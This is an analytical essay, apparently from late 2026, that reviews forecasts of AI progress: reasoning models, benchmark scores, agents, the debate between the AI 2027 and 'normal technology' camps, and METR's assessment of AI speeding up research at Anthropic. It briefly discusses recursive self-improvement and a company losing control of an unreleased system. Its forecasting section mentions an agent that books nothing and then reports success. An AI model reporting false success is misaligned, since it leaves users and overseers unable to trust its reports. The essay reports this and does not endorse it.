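o3 scored 22 points higher than GPT-4o, with almost no difference in pretraining. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) attributes much of that gain to reinforcement learning. In Newport's analogy, GPT-4.5 was the better car, but o3 beat it by 12 points.

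Epoch AI finds that the best score among models without reasoning rose by about 6 points a year. At that rate, a 22-point gain would take more than three and a half years. OpenAI had released o3 in April 2025, so this gain had already happened when Newport wrote that post-training could not deliver continued large leaps.

The index as a whole sped up at about the time Newport thinks progress flattened. Epoch AI dates the change to April 2024, after which the best score grew almost twice as fast as before. In another analysis, Epoch AI found acceleration on three of four measures, apparently because of reasoning models. The best score was 154 in November 2025, when Google released Gemini 3 Pro. *The Epoch Brief* of 11 November 2026 reported a record of 174 for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, a rise of 20 points in a year, compared with the 14 a year that had been typical since September 2024.

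It is less clear that the industry has accelerated a second time. In a late 2026 comment on *nostalgebraist's Shortform* (2024), a thread on the forum LessWrong, the pseudonymous nostalgebraist argues that each company's rate of progress doubled only once, OpenAI's in 2024 and Anthropic's in late 2025. Anthropic's speed-up from reasoning models may have come later than OpenAI's. Even on this reading, neither company slowed down.

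The largest change is in mathematics. FrontierMath is Epoch AI's set of very hard mathematics problems, and Tier 4 is its hardest part. When Tier 4 launched in July 2025, a month before Newport's article, the best score was about 5%, according to the Chinese technology outlet QbitAI. In September 2026 OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6%, which the newsletter Latent Space described as completely saturating the test. Epoch AI had revised the problems in between, but that can't plausibly explain such a large difference.

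This result shows that progress was not "incremental", though it may still have been "focused". Mathematics is well suited to reinforcement learning because a computer can often check the answers automatically. Someone could accept the FrontierMath score and still doubt that the same methods would help much with, say, managing a sales team.

Kaplan's article also suggests that progress doesn't depend only on ever larger training runs. According to Faisal, Kaplan writes that Anthropic used fewer than 10^26 operations to train most of its 2026 Claude models, including some that advanced the frontier. Outsiders had assumed it used far more. Better algorithms had contributed more than raw computing power. The 2020 scaling law describes how loss falls as a developer adds computing power to a given method, but a better method gives a lower loss for the same computing power. Newport may have been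 right that making models bigger had stopped working well, but it didn't follow that models would stop improving.

### Agents in 2025 and 2026

In his December 2025 article, Newport turned to agents. Altman had predicted that the first agents might "join the workforce" that year, and Marc Benioff, who runs the software company Salesforce, had talked of a "digital labor revolution" worth trillions of dollars. They had some reason for optimism, because programming agents such as Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex could already handle problems with many steps, and it seemed natural that the skill would carry over to other work.

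According to Newport, nothing comparable to Claude Code appeared for other office jobs. His example was ChatGPT Agent, OpenAI's general-purpose agent, which spent fourteen minutes trying and failing to choose a value from a drop-down menu on a real-estate website. He concluded that nobody knew how to build the digital employees the industry had promised.

Newport cites two people in support, but they disagree about whether AI agents will eventually work. Marcus told him that agents built on language models would never deliver, because they were "clumsy tools on top of clumsy tools". Andrej Karpathy, a co-founder of OpenAI, said the industry had overpredicted and that this was the "Decade of the Agent". Newport presents this as implicit agreement with Marcus, but Karpathy was revising the timeline and still expected a great deal from agents.

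Programming probably came first partly for the same reason as mathematics, since software can run a program and test whether it works. A commenter under Newport's post also suggested a commercial reason: booking flights or negotiating house prices is messier than coding and mainly helps consumers, while a coding agent promises savings to the executives who decide what to buy.

By September 2026, agents had improved a good deal at ordinary computer work. OpenAI says GPT-6 Astra can fill out online forms, update customer records and organize a calendar, chores much like those the company's product chief had promised for 2025. On OSWorld 2.0, a benchmark for using a computer, Astra scored 72.6% at roughly 40 minutes per task, up from 65.7% at roughly 75 minutes for an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol.

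These are long tasks, and an agent stuck on drop-down menus would make little progress on them. But if each task has a 72.6% chance of success and failures are independent, an agent would complete five in a row only about one time in five, so someone still has to check the work. Newport's description of 2025 holds up well, and Karpathy's timing now looks much more accurate than Marcus's "never".

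### Somers and the question of thinking

Newport doubted the industry's forecasts, but he didn't dismiss what the models do. When Somers published "The Case That A.I. Is Thinking" in November 2025, Newport praised it. Drawing partly on Eric Baum's 2003 book *What Is Thought?*, Somers defines thinking as prediction from a compressed model. He asked researchers how language models work and found that predicting the next token looks a lot like thinking in this sense. Somers does not believe ChatGPT has an inner life, but he thinks it has a grasp of what it is talking about, and he counts that as an underappreciated kind of thinking.

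In a later essay, Pachocki describes pretraining as training a compressor, which is mathematically equivalent to training a predictor. He says that the industry's other methods mostly harness the intelligence this produces. If Somers's definition is right, loss roughly measures how good a model is at one part of thinking.

Newport contrasts Somers with the biologist Bret Weinstein, who told the podcaster Joe Rogan that a language model is like a baby, running little experiments to find out what to say to get what it wants. Newport objects that Weinstein made up a story to explain the model's behavior and drew conclusions from that story without looking at how the model works. He argues that because its weights are fixed, the network can't experiment, want things or plan, though he accepts that it can hold an impressive amount of understanding.

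This argument is persuasive about the network but less so about an agent, whose feedback loop lets it try something else when a step fails. One of Newport's readers made this point in the comments. "It doesn't plan" is a poor description of a system that spends 40 minutes working through a task, though the feedback loop doesn't show that agents are conscious.

### Newport's position in 2026

In 2026 Newport wrote about AI's effect on jobs. In *Who Asked For This?* he made fun of the habit of crediting AI with opposite effects, after reading that it was shrinking the job market for new graduates and also that it was expanding that market. His magazine article "Instead of Taking Your Job, A.I. Might Transform It" was more constructive. He introduced it by noting that some executives were retreating from their forecasts. Altman said he was "delighted" to have been wrong about a jobs apocalypse,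 and Amodei now expected AI to replace large parts of jobs and change what people did in them.

For the article, Newport interviewed several small business owners who used AI heavily, mostly to write quick, rough programs that simplified parts of their operations. This reminded him of a summer job in high school, when he built simple tools for a consulting firm, including a timesheet tool and an inventory tracker. Those tools did not put any consultants out of work, and he concluded that AI did not seem to be eliminating large numbers of jobs so far.

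A few interviews with owners can't show what large employers will do, and owners have less reason than employees to notice a job that was never advertised. But the interviews weaken the distinction Newport drew in December between programming and everything else. Small programs can do much of office work, so an agent that is good only at programming can still be useful to a business with no programmers. Newport told NPR in August 2025 to expect more custom tools for particular jobs. He expected software companies to build them, but by 2026 some customers were building their own.

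## Where the views part, and the evidence by late 2026

### What the two teams agree on

In July 2025, Larsen, Kapoor and the computer scientist Nicholas Carlini went to a two-day workshop, where they looked for strong disagreements about the next few years and, to their surprise, found none. Carlini then drafted an article, which authors from both teams revised until it represented their views. Asterisk published it that November as *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*. It lists eleven points of agreement.

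Several of these depend on "strong AGI", meaning AI that can do virtually everything people can do, just as well but faster and more cheaply. Both teams think AI will be a normal technology until strong AGI exists, and that things would not be normal at all if companies built and deployed it within the next decade.

They thought AI might match the best humans on most existing benchmarks by 2027 or 2028, but none of them would be very surprised if it still couldn't reliably book a flight to Paris at the end of 2029. A system can have a high average score and still make mistakes no travel agent would, such as failing to navigate the website, booking nothing and then reporting success.

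The AI 2027 and normal technology camps agree that nobody has solved alignment and that today's AI should not control critical systems such as nuclear weapons. Both want independent auditors to test AI systems during training, and governments to watch for a secret "intelligence explosion" driven by recursive self-improvement.

One of their shared forecasts already looks too cautious. They expected that AI would still be unable to discover new science independently in early 2029, but OpenAI's models were producing groundbreaking mathematics in 2026. They still disagreed widely about the longer term. Kokotajlo's median date for strong AGI was 2030, Larsen's was 2033 and Lifland's was 2035. Narayanan and Kapoor expected people to outperform the best AI in many jobs for at least another 50 years.

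### Whether AI research by AI leads to a rapid rise in capability

Alexander set out the AI 2027 team's case against Narayanan and Kapoor in the AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*. The team expects recursive self-improvement to begin within two to ten years and to produce systems that can overcome most of the obstacles described in the normal technology essay. Narayanan and Kapoor had predicted that automation would increase gradually rather than at a single discontinuous moment. Alexander accepts that description but argues that gradual change can still be dangerously steep, like the face of Mount Everest.

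Narayanan and Kapoor also argue that the real world limits how fast AI can learn. Self-driving cars took more than two decades to develop because safety concerns limited how quickly companies could gather experience on the road. Alexander replies that teenagers learn to drive in a few months, so AI is slow because it uses data inefficiently, which can improve. His comparison slightly overstates the gap, since a teenager has already spent sixteen years learning how objects and people move.

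Narayanan and Kapoor have better examples in drug testing and economic policy. A more efficient learner needs fewer trials, but somebody still has to give the drug to patients and wait to see what it does. Alexander suggests that an efficient enough AI could learn about society from ChatGPT's hundreds of millions of daily conversations. That might help with economic policy, but it is hard to see how it could replace a drug trial.

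They also disagree about whether superintelligence is a coherent idea. Alexander grants that there may be no answer to whether Mozart was smarter than Einstein, but says Mozart was definitely smarter than a tree shrew. That comparison seems enough to make sense of AI that is much smarter than people, but it doesn't show how much power the extra intelligence would bring, which is what Narayanan and Kapoor care about.

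They answer the self-improvement argument by saying that outside bottlenecks would remain. They think strong AGI depends on a system's environment as well as its design, so no company could develop it entirely in the lab. In a passage Asterisk quotes, they also acknowledge that their whole thesis might be wrong, and that this is more likely if someone achieves recursive self-improvement.

Alexander's best reply is that AI companies face few of these bottlenecks. They are lightly regulated, are good at using AI, and can use their newest models for research immediately. He thinks superintelligence could later help with the remaining obstacles, for example by persuading bureaucracies to cut red tape. This is a good answer when the bottleneck is a rule or a habit, but a weaker one when it is a lack of real-world data.

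### How the 2025 predictions fared

In February 2026, Lifland and Kokotajlo compared the scenario's first year with what had happened. According to the AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026), quantitative progress was roughly 65% as fast as predicted, while most qualitative predictions were on schedule.

To get the 65% figure, they gave each prediction a pace, with 1 meaning on schedule and 0.5 meaning half as fast. Seven of the fifteen predictions were about computing power, so they averaged within each category before combining the categories. This gave 58% to 66%, depending on the kind of average. Counting every prediction equally would have given a mean of 75% or a median of 84%.

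The individual results varied a lot. OpenAI's annualized revenue reached about $20 billion, compared with a predicted $18 billion. Its valuation reached $500 billion in October 2025, four months later than predicted. AI 2027 predicted that the best score on SWE-bench Verified, a test of programming problems, would rise from 72% to 85% by mid-2025, but it reached only 74.5%. METR's task lengths grew at 66% of the pace predicted in the graph originally published with the forecast, which contained an error, and at 104% of the pace in the corrected graph.

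The scenario's financial predictions for 2025 were more or less on schedule, but the worst result was for the measure that matters most to the dispute, how much AI speeds up AI research. The team had lowered its estimate for early 2025 so much that its new figure for the end of the year was about the same as the scenario's figure for the beginning. The overall grade of 65% is therefore too generous for the self-improvement argument.

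The grade also gives a rough forecast. The scenario was published in April 2025 and has takeoff starting 21 months later, in January 2027. At 65% of that pace, the 21 months become 32, so takeoff would start in late 2027 and, by the same method, end in mid-2029. After allowing for slower growth in computing power and staff, the team moved the range to mid-2028 through mid-2030.

### The changing date of the automated coder

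The team's main milestone is now the automated coder. An AI company has reached it when it would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for software engineering. The AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025), released that December, put full automation of coding three to five years later than the team's previous model had, largely because it assumed that AI would speed up research less before that point. The forecast dates then started moving earlier.

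| Forecast made in | Milestone | Date |
|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | Superhuman coder | Authors' medians from 2028 to 2030 |
| December 2025 | Automated coder | Kokotajlo's median late 2029 |
| April 2026 | Automated coder | Kokotajlo's median mid-2028 |
| August 2026 | Automated coder | Slightly earlier |
| November 2026 | Superhuman AI researcher | Probably 2027, according to all the authors |

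Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead (2026) explain the April change in *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*. Kokotajlo now thought that the length of task AI could complete was doubling every 4 months instead of every 5.5. Claude Opus 4.6 had also impressed him so much that he lowered the task length he thought an automated coder would need from three years to one. That reduction removes about 1.6 doublings, or roughly six months at his new rate, so about a third of the total shift came from one judgment about what the milestone requires. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) concede in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* that it is unclear what task length corresponds to an automated coder, or whether any finite length does. They added two other methods, based on company revenue and on how much AI speeds up programmers.

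The latest update, *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026), is much more dramatic. It forecasts that a superhuman AI researcher will probably arrive in 2027 unless companies deliberately slow down. With such a system, a company would rather rely on AI alone than employ the world's best human researchers without AI. In *AI 2027* this milestone comes a few months after the automated coder, so the new forecast implies that the coder will also arrive by 2027. The update also gives a 35–65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work will arrive before 2028.

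Their simple extrapolations give dates from July 2027 to mid-2028. The agreement between them offers only limited support, because the methods draw on much of the same recent data, some of it self-reported. The team deserves credit for publishing its changes of mind in both directions. But its forecast moved later by years and then back again within twelve months, so it depends heavily on the newest evidence.

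### Evidence from inside Anthropic and OpenAI

The newest evidence came mainly from METR. A small team from the group spent eleven weeks between August and October 2026 examining internal data at Anthropic and interviewed about 15 employees. According to the summary in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026), METR found that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before. Faster growth in training compute did not explain the speedup. METR tentatively attributed about 80% of the current acceleration to help from AI.

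Four-fifths of a doubling is a factor of about 1.7 if one multiplies, or 1.8 if one adds. Lifland and colleagues use 1.7, which they calculate is five months ahead of the scenario in *AI 2027*. In August, the chance of a speed-up that large by November was less than 4% even in Kokotajlo's version of their model. If growth in computing power supplies half of AI progress, as *AI 2027* assumes, algorithmic progress would have to be about 2.4 times as fast as usual to make overall progress 1.7 times as fast.

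This counts against something both teams had believed. They had agreed in their joint article that automating part of AI research would speed up the whole, "but not dramatically so", because some other part would become the bottleneck. Anthropic's own safety policy counts a doubling of the earlier pace as dramatic acceleration if AI is plausibly the cause. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, thinks the company has already crossed that threshold. (Cotra works at METR but did not take part in the assessment.)

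The estimate is very uncertain, though. It ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how the benchmarks are analyzed, and falls to 1.4 when other companies' models are included. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, is not surprised by the acceleration, but grants that the public models alone could be read as showing one jump and otherwise no change in pace. METR also thinks other factors probably mattered more than AI's help in late 2025. That fits the suggestion that Anthropic got its gains from reasoning models later than OpenAI did.

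METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) says that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, and that much of this evidence had several plausible interpretations. Both teams had asked for information about AI progress to get out of the companies quickly. In this case METR, an outside group, saw a good deal of it, but the public saw much less and can't check the most important part.

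OpenAI's figures are about individual tasks. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), published in November, estimates that the company's agents completed 46% of the research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. The success rate was 79% for monitoring training runs but only 25% for writing the code that serves models to users. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that some researchers were using up to $23,000 worth of coding agents a day.

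Doubling the success rate in seven months is a large improvement, but it doesn't make research twice as fast. Suppose agents did 46% of the work on a project instantly and perfectly. The other 54% would still take as long as before, so the project would go about 1.85 times as fast. In practice, people have to check the agents' work, and experiments take time to run. On the other hand, researchers can run several agents at once and try ideas they would otherwise have skipped. The 46% also depends on which tasks researchers hand over, and that probably changes as the agents improve.

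OpenAI had made a similar point in a September post announcing that it had built an "automated research intern". It expected overall progress to lag behind its measures of code and experiments because AI research has many potential bottlenecks. People still set the priorities and judged which results to pursue. The company aims to build an automated AI researcher by March 2028.

Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) offer evidence about that kind of judgment in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*. They describe a test in which AI agents tried to do open-ended AI research and write papers about it. Expert reviewers unambiguously rejected the papers. The test complements METR's estimate, which rests mostly on tasks with clear answers. But it shows only what the agents could do alone, and agents that can't write a good paper might still double the output of people who can.

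Two further results would do much to settle the question. The first is whether the pace keeps rising. A company could get a single large gain from good coding agents and then have to wait for experiments, whereas a self-improvement loop should make each new generation of models arrive faster or improve more. If Anthropic were still at about twice its old pace at the end of 2027, that would favor Narayanan and Kapoor. The second is whether agents start to pass the open-ended tests, which Kapoor and his co-authors plan to repeat with better models. Neither will be easy to judge. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports that these capabilities are also getting harder to measure.

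### How fast AI changes work and the economy

Narayanan and Kapoor expect organizations to change slowly even if AI improves quickly. Their original essay cites hospitals and courts, where models that predict sepsis or criminal behavior mostly use decades-old statistical methods. Alexander replies that hospitals and courts are the most cautious users, and that the boldest users determine how fast a technology spreads. One study found that 76% of doctors used ChatGPT in clinical decisions, mostly without needing a hospital's approval. Another found that the share of legal professionals using AI rose from 19% to 79% in a year.

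Such surveys count a doctor who asks one question a month the same as one who asks fifty a day. Narayanan and Kapoor point out that 40% of American adults had used generative AI by August 2024, but for only 0.5–3.5% of working hours. Alexander answers that hours are a poor measure too, because people spend only a few minutes a week on Amazon. He is right, but the same objection applies to his own surveys. One has to look at what people produce to find out how much AI has changed work.

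Programming is the best place to look for evidence, because programmers adopted AI early and leave detailed records. A randomized trial by METR found that AI tools from early 2025 slowed experienced open-source developers down. Randomization can separate the effect of AI from other differences between tasks. When Anthropic later surveyed its technical staff, the median answer was that AI doubled their coding speed. The AI Futures Project cites both results. The survey could be right, since the tools, people and dates all differ, but the trial is a good reason not to rely on surveys alone.

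Even if the survey is right, faster coding doesn't bring an equal gain in results. The AI Futures Project infers from the survey that AI software research as a whole is moving well under twice as fast, because experiments also need computing power. Narayanan and Kapoor would expect a similar gap in other industries, since writing code is only one step in making a product.

For the wider economy, the study behind Narayanan and Kapoor's figures on working hours put the gain in labor productivity at 0.125 to 0.875 percentage points, according to the passage the AI Futures Project quotes. Each figure is a quarter of the corresponding share of working hours spent using AI, which implies that people were about 25% more productive while using it. The estimate depends on that 25% being right. It also dates from August 2024, so it doesn't reflect the effects of coding agents released since then.

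Alexander suggests that the simplest measure of how much AI matters to its users might be what they will pay for it. By that measure, AI is spreading fast. OpenAI's revenue is growing, and by September 2025 Claude Code was earning at a rate of more than $500 million a year. Unlike a survey, revenue reflects buyers' actual decisions, but a firm can pay for a tool before it knows whether the tool makes its staff more productive.

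The two teams' forecasts should differ more clearly over the next few years. If organizations are the bottleneck, faster coding should raise output only slowly, as firms reorganize how they review, test and sell software. If AI capability is the bottleneck, better agents should take over much of that work too, and output should catch up within a few generations of models. Output per hour across the economy would be the best test, but a slow one. Even weak growth in output wouldn't rule out rapid AI self-improvement, because the AI Futures Project bases most of its argument on adoption by AI companies, governments and the military.

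### The normal technology view restated

On 10 November 2026, the day Kokotajlo's team moved its forecast to 2027, Kapoor and Narayanan restated their position with Rishi Bommasani as they announced a nonprofit research organization, the Societal Transformation and AI Bottlenecks Lab. They call advanced AI a transformative general-purpose technology and expect its capabilities to keep improving quickly. They still think the pace of its effects will depend more on how fast people and organizations change than on its capabilities.

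They place themselves on a chart with two axes, for how seriously people take AI's potential and how seriously they take the bottlenecks. People who take only the potential seriously expect superintelligence to overcome every obstacle. The authors put many AI executives in this group, along with some of the industry's strongest critics. If they mean critics like the AI 2027 team, that is a little unfair, since the team's scenario also allows for slow regulators and bureaucratic delays. People who take only the bottlenecks seriously treat existing professions and rules as fixed and want technology to fit around them. The authors want more people to take both seriously.

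Kapoor and his co-authors give the example of an enthusiast who says that superintelligence will soon cure nearly all diseases and a skeptic who answers that clinical trials take years. They think the skeptic is right but should also ask whether people can make trials faster without making them unsafe. They also criticize resistance to self-driving cars, which they consider safer than human drivers. Both examples make the bottlenecks seem more like problems to fix than permanent limits on AI.

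Narayanan and Kapoor have also changed how they treat recursive self-improvement. In 2025 they explained why they didn't discuss it much. By November 2026, measuring progress toward it was the first item on their research agenda, and they wanted early warning of it. They have not adopted the AI 2027 team's view, and they see a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on tasks with checkable answers and on open-ended ones.

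The disagreement matters for what governments should do now. Lifland and colleagues want an industry-wide pause or slowdown, followed by an international agreement, because they think companies are not on track to align a superhuman AI researcher. Kapoor and colleagues want to make resilience central, and expect highly capable models to remain widely available. Resilience would help with many harms from widespread use, but it would do less about a company losing control of a system it had not yet released. A pause meant to prevent that would have to come early.
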